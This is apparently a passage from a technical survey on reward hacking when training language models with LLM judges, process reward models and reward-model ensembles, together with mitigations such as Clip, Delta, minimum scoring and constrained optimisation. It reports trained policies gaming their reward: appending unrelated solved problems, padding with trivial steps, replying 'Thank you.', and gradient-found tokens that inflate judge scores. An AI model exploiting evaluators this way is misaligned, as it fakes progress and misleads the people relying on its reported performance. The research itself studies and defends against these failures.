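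The policy learned to trick all three judges. It attempted the assigned problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, it had to find the length of a walk in minutes, which was 204. It answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a matrix by −1/2, and the judge gave the whole text a reward of 1. With the two judges that marked steps, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. The verdict-only judge worked until about step 400. In every case, accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

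The formula did not require the verdict to be about the assigned problem. Rahman and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the verdict by a format check. A solution earned zero reward unless it had exactly one answer section and exactly one marked final result, with nothing after the answer. This check stops the policy from appending solutions but doesn't make the judge better at recognising valid reasoning.

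### Where step labels come from

Process reward models (PRMs) evaluate individual reasoning steps, and most give each step a number instead of a written verdict. Training a PRM requires many solutions with each step labelled correct or incorrect, and what the labels measure depends on how they were made.

Human labels are the most direct kind of step label, but they are expensive. PRM800K, a widely used dataset, has 800,000 step labels covering only 12,000 problems.

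An easier method is to check whether a model can still reach the correct answer after a given step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model complete each partial solution eight times. They labelled the latest step as correct if at least one completion ended in the right answer. If each completion succeeds with probability 0.3, the step has a 94% chance of being labelled correct. These labels don't measure whether the step made progress. A pointless step leaves the chance that a completion succeeds almost unchanged, so it usually gets the same label as a useful one.

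Rahman and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and used a majority vote to decide whether each step was correct, without human labels or correct answers. When the researchers labelled 788 steps themselves, without seeing the model's labels, they agreed with the majority vote on 89% of steps and with a single check on 76%.

A PRM trained on these votes scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, compared with 66.4 for a PRM trained on labels from a checker that could see the correct answer. Seeing the answer led the checker to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right and to reject sound ones when it was wrong.

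Majority votes thus worked well as labels even though they failed as a direct reward. Rahman and colleagues collected the votes before training the policy, so the policy could not change them by making its own attempts more alike. The policy could still learn to exploit errors in the PRM trained on those votes.

### Why adding step scores pays for length

The standard way to turn step scores into a return is to add them up, like any other rewards. If every score is positive, each extra step increases the total.

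Gao and colleagues used a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus the sum of the step scores, each between 0 and 1. A correct ten-step solution with an average step score of 0.95 would earn 14.5. Twenty filler steps scoring 0.9 each would add 18, more than three times the reward for a correct answer.

They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with this reward using PPO. One solution, to a problem asking for the tenth term of a number sequence, began with vague steps such as "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97, and ended with steps that were a single word or an emoji. The solution earned a total of 146.42, so it must have had more than 140 steps. The PRM correctly gave the nonsense steps at the end low scores, from 0.12 to 0.20, but the total still rose because every positive score adds to the sum.

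A fixed penalty for each step may not solve this problem. With a penalty of 0.5, a filler step that scores 0.9 still earns 0.4. In tests on artificial solutions, Gao and colleagues found that penalising length and dividing by length could still favour repetition over a correct solution. They proposed two other remedies, Clip and Delta.

Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score *s_k* and replaces any positive result with zero:

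reward for step *k* = min(*s_k* − η, 0)

With η at 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and one that scores 0.2 loses 0.7, so extra steps can no longer add reward. But a policy can avoid all penalties by writing very little, so it needs the outcome reward as an incentive to solve the problem.

Delta computes a step's reward by subtracting the next step's score from its own. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no process reward because the outcome reward covers it. If four steps score 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.5, −0.4, 0.8 and 0. The intermediate scores cancel, so the rewards total 0.9, the first step's score. The rewards from the second step onward total 0.4, the second step's score. Each step before the last therefore gets credit for its own quality, and later filler steps cannot increase that credit.

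The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set when the policy always chose its most likely next token. All the trained models received the outcome reward.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% |
| Outcome only | 30.58% |
| Outcome and raw step scores | 11.16% |
| Outcome and Clip | 30.30% |
| Outcome and Delta | 30.68% |
| Outcome, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The result for raw scores is from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance fell further after that. Clip and Delta prevented a severe drop in performance, but using both improved on the outcome reward alone by less than one point.

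### Replacing the sum with the minimum

When designers use a PRM to choose between finished solutions, they often rate each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to training. In its method, PURE, the return for every step up to and including the worst one is the lowest score in the solution, and the return for later steps is zero. The PRM, trained on PRM800K, can give negative scores. The table compares the two rules on a made-up solution.

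| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the solution | 0.8 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Name a formula | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Calculate incorrectly | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| State the result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The sum gives the planning steps the most credit even though the solution fails, while the minimum gives a negative return to every step that led up to the error. PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores, so the rest of the training code can add up the weighted scores as usual.

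Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both rules. With the sum, training collapsed by step 25. At step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The model had learned to plan without solving anything. When asked to calculate a trigonometric expression, for example, it listed seven stages of a solution, including which identities to use, but never substituted the numbers.

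With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps, but every run that used only the PRM eventually showed reward hacking. In the main run, it began at step 270, when PRM reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had started to give replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing.

Using the minimum score gives no reward for adding steps, but it favours solutions that avoid risky steps. If the solution in the table had stopped after naming the formula, its lowest score would have been 0.8 instead of −0.4. A polite phrase is even safer because it contains no mathematics that could be wrong. The PRM also scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for "Thank you" cannot depend on whether anything follows.

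The way advantages were calculated led to a different exploit. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average per-step score of the other attempts from every step of a solution. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1 in total and a one-step solution loses only 0.1, although taking the minimum gives no more reward for ten steps than for one. The software split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped using them and wrote its whole solution as a single step. Subtracting a baseline at each token instead removed the benefit of writing fewer steps.

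Cheng and colleagues saw another collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with doubled PRM rewards and a separate outcome reward for correct answers. It began at step 361 with long, highly repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and by step 365 accuracy had collapsed. When the researchers gave such solutions no outcome reward, the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed.

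### Exploiting averages and step counts

Averaging the step scores also limits the total, but a policy can raise an average by adding easy steps. Rahman and colleagues tested a reward equal to 0.4 times the share of steps that the judge marked correct plus 0.6 times its verdict on the whole solution. If a solution has ten steps and two are wrong, that share is 80%. Adding 20 trivial but correct steps raises it to 93%, even though both errors remain.

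The policy soon learned to do this. It solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80, but used 39 at training step 270, with separate steps for stating that a number was in base *b*, writing out its value and simplifying the expression. Both answers were right, but the longer solution gave the judge more steps to approve. Of the reward formulas compared, this one led to the lowest accuracy.

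A second formula, called Selective Advantage, applied the verdict on the whole solution only to steps whose marks agreed with it. In a failed solution, for example, only the steps marked incorrect became less likely. The formula therefore avoids discouraging sound steps, but it can discourage errors only if the judge finds them. As solutions grew longer, the judge marked few steps as incorrect, so the formula had little effect on errors. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept growing.

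A third formula had the opposite effect. Without a step penalty, the policy learned to write single-step solutions. The formula gave each step +1/*n* if correct and −1/*n* if incorrect, where *n* is the number of steps, and combined these rewards with the verdict. A ten-step solution with two errors receives 0.6 from the step rewards. If the policy puts the same text in a single step and the judge approves it, that step receives 1. The judge still tried to divide the text into smaller parts, but it typically marked the first part correct, and that mark determined the reward.

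### Fluent style and valid logic

These exploits might matter less if the PRM could reliably distinguish valid reasoning from text that only resembles it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in three ways, using PRMs from two families, Skywork and Qwen. They used the last step's score for the Skywork models, because those estimate the chance of eventual success, and the lowest step score for the Qwen model, because it is designed to find the first error.

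They first edited existing solutions without training a policy. Rewording, lengthening or shortening a solution without changing its meaning usually changed the score by less than 0.1. Other edits changed the logic or the question. The table shows the average change in score for four of the edits.

| Edit | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Skywork, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
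| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

With the question removed, a PRM's score cannot be based on whether the solution answers it, yet Qwen's average score hardly changed. This suggests that Qwen can give a high score mainly because the solution is internally coherent, which is the weakness in the coat example. The paper is inconsistent about solutions paired with an unrelated question. Its text describes Skywork as better at detecting the mismatch, but its summary table shows a larger average drop in score for Qwen.

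In the table, both PRMs responded much more strongly to changed numbers than to changed wording, and Qwen usually penalised false assumptions. Both check the logic incompletely, with different gaps in each, but the results do not support the sharp distinction Tiwari and colleagues draw when they conclude that current PRMs are fluency detectors instead of reasoning verifiers.

For the second test, they used the PRM's gradients to find text that would raise its scores. They optimised up to 100 tokens on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions from 2025. On the 2025 solutions, the average score from the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model rose from 0.305 to 0.924. The added text was largely formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's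 fell from 0.287 to 0.245. The researchers think Qwen's score did not rise because raising one step's score does not help if another remains low.

In the third test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems with GRPO, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1 within 100 steps, accuracy fell to zero, and every reply was just the sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Scoring by the minimum had protected the Qwen PRM against added tokens, but it also gave full reward to a reply that never started the solution, much as it had in PURE.

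To find out how much of the increase with Skywork came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained policy's averaged 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rewording. The drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gain from training, so the researchers attribute that share to style.

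The other 57% of the gain survived rewording, but it does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since some of it could have come from elaborate mathematics that was still wrong. The result also shows how optimisation can weaken a safeguard. Rewording ordinary solutions hardly affected their scores, but the trained policy had apparently found a style that the PRM scored much higher, which is an example of extremal Goodhart.

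The policy was also very weak for these problems. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3% to 4% is about one correct answer. Even training with a perfect PRM might not have enabled such a small model to solve them, so the experiment does not rule out that the same PRMs could help a more capable policy.

### Where step scores raised accuracy

PRMs improved training in several experiments where the designers had removed the easiest exploits. The table compares the best versions with training on the outcome reward alone. The studies used different tests, so figures are comparable only within each row.

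| Study and policy | Outcome only | With a PRM | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 30.6% | 31.4% | Clip, Delta and outcome reward |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 49.3% | Minimum, best saved version |
| Cheng and colleagues, same policy | 48.3% | 53.3% | As above, plus true answers for 10% of questions |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.9% | 47.4% | Verdict only, strict format |

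Gao and colleagues also tested the outcome reward on larger and more specialised models, with and without step scores adjusted by Clip and Delta. Adding the step scores improved results on almost every measure, and the gains were larger when the policy sampled its answers than when it always chose the most likely token.

PURE's main benefit may be speed. Cheng and colleagues found that training with the PRM took about 30% as many training steps as training with the outcome reward to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems. A reward for correct answers, based on true answers to 800 of the 8,000 training questions, also kept training stable. This reward was separate from the PRM's scores, whereas other methods use step scores only together with the outcome.

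The rise from 48.3% to 53.3% is less convincing than it looks because nearly all of it comes from one of the five tests, AMC23, which has only 40 questions. Accuracy on that test was 82.5% instead of 60%. On the other four tests, accuracy averaged 46.0% with the PRM and some true answers, and 45.3% with the outcome reward alone. But the same combination also improved the five-test average for two other base models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. All these figures come from the best version saved during training, and choosing it requires questions with known answers.

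Rahman and colleagues report a more consistent gain. Their judge that explained its reasoning beat the outcome reward on all six mathematics tests. The headline figures use one attempt per problem. With 16 attempts per problem, which is less noisy, the average over the six tests was 45.2% with this judge and 41.4% with the outcome reward. A judge that marked steps without explaining them reached only 40.3%, so step labels alone did not produce the improvement.

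The comparison does not isolate the benefit of judging steps, because the judge had twice as many parameters as the policy and learned from an even larger model. It may have given the policy knowledge that checking the final answer could not. Of the methods that used the marks for individual steps, Selective Advantage scored highest, with 44.0% on three of the tests, compared with 41.1% for the same judge's verdict alone and 38% for the outcome reward.

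## Combining several proxies whose errors differ

Combining proxies helps when a trick that raises one score does not raise the others. For example, padding a solution with easy steps raises the share of steps that a judge approves without making the right answer more probable, and naming a guess early can make the right answer more probable without proving the subgoals. If a designer rewards the average of four such signals, a trick that raises only one of them adds a quarter of the reward it would add if that signal were used on its own, while real progress that raises all four keeps its full reward. Averaging does not reduce the reward for a trick that raises all four.

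### Independent errors, not unrelated proxies

When proxies are combined, the correlation between their errors matters more than the correlation between the proxies themselves. Each proxy can be written as true quality plus an error, P = *q* + *e*. If quality and both errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, each proxy has a variance of 2, and the covariance between the proxies is 1 because they share *q*. Their correlation is therefore 0.5, which comes entirely from the quality that both measure. Halving the variance of the errors would make both proxies better and raise their correlation to 0.67.

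Uncorrelated proxies may still measure nothing useful. For example, the number of commas in a proof and the hour the model wrote it are probably uncorrelated, but neither indicates whether the proof is correct.

Two scores can also have a correlation of 0.5 when neither tracks quality and both are higher for long answers. To tell these cases apart, a designer has to know the true quality of some attempts and compare the errors directly.

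### What averaging removes

Suppose a designer averages J proxies whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another. The variance of the averaged error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², which gives

variance of the averaged error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With four proxies, this is 0.25σ² if the errors are independent and 0.625σ² if ρ is 0.5. In the second case, the four proxies reduce the variance only as much as 1.6 independent ones would. Adding more proxies shrinks the 1/J term toward zero but never brings the variance below ρσ², so at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand proxies reduce the variance slightly less than two independent ones would.

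The table applies this to the earlier example in which a designer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 proofs. Quality and each proxy's error have a variance of 1, and all errors are normally distributed.

| Proxies averaged | Error variance, ρ = 0 | Quality of chosen proof | Error variance, ρ = 0.5 | Quality of chosen proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.77 | 1 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 0.75 | 1.90 |
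| 4 | 0.25 | 2.24 | 0.63 | 1.97 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 2.43 | 0.53 | 2.03 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 2.05 |

Two proxies with independent errors do at least as well as any number of proxies whose errors correlate at 0.5. Opposing errors are better still. If one proxy overrates long proofs and another underrates them, and their errors correlate at −0.5, together they reduce the error variance to 0.25, as much as four independent proxies would. A designer who already has several similar proxies therefore gains more from adding one with a different weakness than from adding another of the same kind.

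### How search exploits the remaining error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much harm the remaining error can do when a designer picks the highest-scoring of K candidates. They assume that the averaged error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance *v*. Apart from any constant offset that affects all candidates equally, the chosen candidate's score then overstates its quality by an expected amount of at most

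√(2*v* log K)

The proof uses the fact that, for any positive λ, the largest of K errors is at most 1/λ times the logarithm of the sum of e^(λ × error) over all the candidates. Under the tail assumption, each of these exponentials has an expected value of at most e^(λ²*v*/2), so the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λ*v*/2. Minimizing this bound over λ gives the formula.

The bound on lost quality is twice as large. The chosen candidate scored at least as high as the best one, so its quality can be lower by at most the difference between their errors. That difference is at most the largest error minus the smallest.

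The bound depends on *v* and log K only through their product, so searching over more candidates can cancel the benefit of averaging. With 32 candidates, one proxy with an error variance of 1 gives a bound of 2.63. The average of four such proxies reaches the same bound at 256 candidates if their errors correlate at 0.5, and at about a million if their errors are independent.

The result does not cover heavy-tailed errors, which Kwa and colleagues found very damaging. If the search adapts to earlier scores, the result holds only if the errors stay within the same limits after every step. Afrin and Shihab stress that this condition can fail when training keeps changing the policy. Reinforcement learning may move the policy toward behaviour on which *v* is much larger than the designer measured.

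### Agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose three proxies all give one proof a score of 8 and another a score of 5. The first proof may be better by 3 points, or the two may be equally good and all three proxies may overrate the first by 3 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation from the scores alone can show which is true.

Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises this example. If an answer's true quality increases by any amount and every proxy's error decreases by the same amount, no score changes. To detect a shared error, a designer needs either outside evidence about quality or an additional assumption about how the errors arise.

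Strong agreement between proxies can accompany a larger error in their average. For J proxies with no constant differences between them, whose errors have equal variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the mean score, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. This disagreement and the variance of the averaged error always sum to σ², so for a given σ², closer agreement means that more error remains after averaging. With four proxies and independent errors, the disagreement is 0.75σ² and the remaining error variance is 0.25σ². At a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement is only 0.075σ² and the remaining error variance is 0.925σ².

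Comparing the proxies with a stronger model does not fully solve the problem. If that model underrates an answer by 2, every proxy appears to overrate it by an extra 2, which looks exactly like an error the proxies share. Two outside measures with independent errors would remove this distortion. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families for this purpose, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where the designer had no answer key.

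### How many independent judges a panel contains

Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of real reward models on answers from two small language models. A panel of four reward models, drawn from three model families, reduced error variance about as much as 1.5 independent reward models would, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.55. When the panel picked the best of 32 answers, its score overstated quality by 0.80 for one language model and 0.69 for the other, compared with 1.19 and 1.27 for a single reward model. The panel reduced the loss in quality by less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first language model and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second.

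These figures are based on another reward model's scores, used as the true quality. Errors in that model look like errors shared by the panel, so the four judges may be worth somewhat more than 1.5. The comparison also covers only one panel of each composition, and a different single judge might have done better or worse.

Their audit on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, avoids both weaknesses because it checks answers exactly and includes all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges. Averaging all five judges led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using one (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The table compares ways of combining all five to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 test questions.

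| Rule | Questions with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| CARE, which models shared causes of error | 9.2% |
| Plain mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights based on estimated error covariances | 10.8% |

The gap between 10.0% and 10.8% is a single question, and no rule differed reliably from the mean. Only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, so small differences between rules would also have been hard to detect.

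Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for this task. With 80 pairs of answers, the guaranteed range was so wide that it gave no information. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs. A designer can therefore measure roughly how much error a panel shares, but needs far more data to prove that it is small.

### Ensembles of reward models in training

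Two studies from 2023 tested whether combining reward models prevents reward hacking. They reached different conclusions, partly because their reward models shared errors to different degrees.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on preferences generated by a much larger "gold" model, whose scores served as the true objective. The five used the same training data and the same pretrained base but different random seeds. The researchers compared three ways of combining them:

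- Mean: the average of the five scores.
- Worst case: the lowest of the five scores.
- Uncertainty-weighted: the average minus a coefficient, usually 0.5, times the variance of the five scores.

The first experiment used each rule to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. With accurate labels, all three rules improved the gold score by about 30% over using one reward model. With 25% of the preference labels reversed, to imitate disagreement among human raters, the improvement reached about 75%. However, with these noisy labels, the mean began to select worse answers as the number of candidates grew, while the two cautious rules did not. A single reward model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the mean score without raising the minimum.

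With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline in gold score but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also removed much of the improvement. Combining reward models therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before the proxy failed.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences and varied how much the reward models had in common. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining seeds ranked a different answer first out of 16 more than half the time.

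The researchers built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. A larger reward model compared the summaries each ensemble chose with those of the original policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons on average. This rose to 87.3% for ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% for those whose models differed in pretraining. Reward hacking under reinforcement learning was also least common with different pretraining. Different pretraining therefore reduced ρ in the formula.

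The ensembles did not stop every exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes in the policies' writing that all the ensemble members rewarded:

- A conversational assistant gave about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries trained on human preferences became about twice as long.
- The longest passage they copied from the source also doubled in length.
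- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers.

Ensembles helped least on factual accuracy. The researchers suggest that every reward model had learned the same simple strategy of rewarding short summaries. They explain that disagreement between the models gave no warning because, although an ensemble can estimate uncertainty well for answers similar to its training data, all its members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from that data.

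The researchers found less hacking when the judge was a reward model trained on the same preferences than when it was a separate language model not trained on them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had warned of a related problem, that results from artificial set-ups may not transfer because real reward models are substantially correlated with one another. This limits what Coste and colleagues' success can show about human preferences.

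The two studies also differ on how cautious the combining rule should be. Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between rules. The mean was the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, though the cautious rules did slightly better when the reward models were small. Coste and colleagues found their clearest evidence against the mean with small models, noisy labels and a very large search, where one model's mistake is most likely to decide the result.

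Ensembles that need less compute usually share more of their parts. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later methods that attach several small scoring layers to one network, train several small sets of extra weights for it, or average the weights of separately trained models. Separate sets of extra weights worked better against reward hacking than separate scoring layers alone. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' result, since scoring layers that share everything beneath them have little room to develop different errors.

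### Three signals that measure different things

Theory explains why ensembles help, but it relies on assumptions that a mixture of coherence, information gain and goal distance does not meet. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that averaging more reward models brings the resulting policy's quality closer to that of a policy trained on the true reward. With *n* reward models, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as many models roughly halve it. The proof requires independently drawn reward models whose errors average zero for every answer. The paper leaves systematic errors to future work.

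Systematic errors matter most when the KL penalty is weak. In the paper's setting, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/λ), up to a normalising factor, where λ is the weight of the penalty. If every reward model overrates an answer by 1, so does their average, however many models it includes. The answer's probability relative to a correctly scored answer is then too high by a factor of 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

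Reward models trained on the same preferences all estimate the same quantity, whereas coherence, information gain and goal distance measure different quantities. A coherence reward overrates restated lines every time, and averaging over more attempts will not remove this bias. The scores also have different units. Afrin and Shihab subtract each judge's average score and divide by its spread, but they warn that some scores need a conversion learned from examples of known quality before it makes sense to add them.

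The three signals are attractive mainly because they depend on different information, so their errors may well be less correlated than those of similar reward models.

But training can still go wrong if it reinforces a single fault that all three proxies reward. Suppose a proof depends on one hard lemma, and the model assumes the lemma instead of proving it. The proof is still coherent, because no line contradicts another. Goal distance falls, because the lemma no longer counts as an unproved subgoal. The probability of the right answer rises, because the conclusion now follows easily.

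A correlation measured on ordinary attempts can miss this. Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 attempts, the three proxies' errors are independent with a variance of 1. In the remaining attempt, the model assumes the lemma, and every proxy overrates it by an extra 5. The overall correlation between the errors is only about 0.02, so by the formula the three proxies are worth 2.9 independent ones. But if quality varies as in the earlier examples, a designer who keeps the attempt with the highest average score will pick the faulty proof about 85% of the time, compared with about 60% using just one proxy. Averaging shrinks the random errors that sometimes keep the faulty proof from scoring highest, but leaves the shared error at full size.

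Reinforcement learning then makes the faulty proof more likely on the next attempt. The relevant error correlation is therefore the one on behaviour that training can reach, which may be much higher than the one on attempts available before training.

### When one term takes over

A plain weighted sum has a simpler weakness, even when the proxies share no errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, coherence earns up to 1, and information gain earns up to 4.6, the maximum when the right answer starts at a probability of 1%. The designer also adds 0.1 for each subgoal proved. An ordinary proof has about ten subgoals, which earn 1 in total, so the weights look balanced.

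A model that adds 100 trivial subgoals raises its reward by 10, which is more than the other three terms' combined maximum of 6.6. The weights were balanced only for ordinary proofs, and training shifts the policy toward whichever term is easiest to increase. Dividing the total by the number of proxies does not help, because it leaves the ranking of attempts unchanged.

The next table applies different rules to four proofs whose scores are already on a common scale. The cap limits each score to 2 before averaging, and the last column uses Coste and colleagues' uncertainty-weighted rule with a coefficient of 0.5.

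| Proof | Coherence | Information gain | Progress to goal | Mean | Capped mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, conventional | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Sound, unusual | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −0.50 | 0.46 |
| Padded with trivial subgoals | 0.2 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 2.07 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −1.80 |
| Assumes the hard lemma | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

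The mean ranks the padded proof highest. The other rules reject it, but they all choose the proof that assumes the lemma. The minimum and the disagreement penalty also rank the unusual sound proof below the conventional one, because its coherence score is low.

Disagreement between unlike proxies often reflects a real difference in what they measure rather than an error. A useful exploratory step may increase the distance to the goal while revealing a lot about the answer, and taking the minimum of the two proxies would give it little credit. Capping each proxy avoids this problem, but once a proxy reaches its cap, the policy gets no further reward for real progress on that measure. If the designer sets the cap too high, the policy can still earn extra reward by padding.

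The minimum is also meaningless if the scores have different offsets. Eisenstein and colleagues found this problem even among similar reward models. Preference training determines only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so each model may add any constant to all its scores for that prompt. Suppose one model scores two answers 1 and 3, and another scores them 12 and 11. The minimum is then the first model's score for both answers. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a term to the reward models' training that pulled the sum of the two scores toward zero.

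Separate normalisation, which IGPO uses, puts each proxy on its own scale within a group of attempts. In a group of 16, no attempt can score more than about 3.9 standard deviations above the average on any proxy, so padding cannot completely dominate a single update. But the most padded attempts still score above average, and the policy can add more padding in every round. Normalisation also magnifies differences that are too small to matter, as it did with Wang's household agents.

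### Constraints instead of fixed weights

A constraint requires a proxy to reach a set level and gives no reward for exceeding it. This suits a proxy that is informative only up to a point. For example, making an incoherent proof readable may help the model reach a correct answer, but polishing it further probably will not.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, apply this idea to rewards made of several components. They look for each component's proxy point, the level beyond which raising it no longer improves an independent evaluation. Correlations between the components affect these points, so a limit found by training on one component alone may be wrong for the combination. Their method uses constraints to keep each component near its point, with weights that adjust during training.

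The weights in such methods are called Lagrange multipliers. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) uses a simple version to limit how often an agent breaks a rule:

new weight = old weight + η · (average violations − allowed violations)

Here η sets the speed of adjustment. If a designer allows one unsupported step per proof, the policy averages three, and η is 0.1, the penalty weight rises by 0.2. If the policy later averages 0.5 unsupported steps, the weight falls by 0.05. The weight cannot go below zero, and a fixed maximum stops it from growing forever when no policy the agent can learn satisfies the limit. These weights respond to measured behaviour, unlike an annealing schedule that follows a timetable.

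The designer still has to know where to set the limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which used the method as a baseline with a single learned reward model, trained several policies without a KL penalty and compared their proxy scores with the scores a gold model gave them. It then chose the most cautious of the proxy points. Repeated runs take a lot of compute, and Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a method that searches for the points during one run. But finding the point beyond which quality stops improving requires a measure of quality other than the proxy.

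Constraints can express goals that fixed weights cannot. Suppose policy A scores 10 on coherence and 0 on progress toward the goal, policy B scores 0 and 10, and policy C scores 4 on both. If the two weights add up to 1, C always totals 4, while A or B totals at least 5, so no choice of weights makes C the best. Only C meets a requirement that every attempt score at least 3 on both measures.

A requirement on average scores raises a different problem. Alternating between A and B gives an average of 5 on each measure, which is better than C. But unequal weights favour A or B alone, and equal weights give A, B and every mixture of them the same total, so no weighting makes alternating the single best choice. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that standard methods with adjustable multipliers can fail for this reason. It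 proposes giving the policy the current multipliers as an extra input, so that the policy can switch behaviour as they change.

Adding many constraints may also stall learning. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the policies that satisfy every constraint may lie in separate regions, with no gradual path between them. To address this, it adds a constraint on how often the agent completes the task. While the agent completes the task too rarely, that constraint's multiplier increases the weight on the dense task reward, so the agent does not just satisfy the other constraints without completing the task.

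### Training against the worst plausible reward

Instead of choosing one combination of proxies, a designer can train a policy to do well under every true reward that is compatible with the available evidence. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, in which the proxy has a correlation *r* with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. For each candidate policy, they calculate the worst result over all rewards with that correlation, then train the policy to make this worst result as good as possible:

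worst-case gain = *r* · *g* − √(1 − *r*²) · √(χ² − *g*²)

As in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, *g* is the proxy gain and χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. Subtracting *g*² limits the penalty to movement that did not raise the proxy. With *r* at 0.8 and both *g* and χ² at 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.8, compared with 0.5 under the earlier bound. If χ² rises to 4, the new bound is −0.24 and the earlier one is −0.25. The new formula therefore helps most when the policy changes little except in ways that raise the proxy.

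A second version of the method, closer to a combination of proxies, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown, nonnegative weights. The policy trains against the weights that would give it the lowest reward, among those that fit the proxy's correlation with the true reward. A designer could use coherence, information gain and goal distance as the features without deciding in advance how much each one matters. The designer could also see from these worst-case weights which signal the policy was neglecting.

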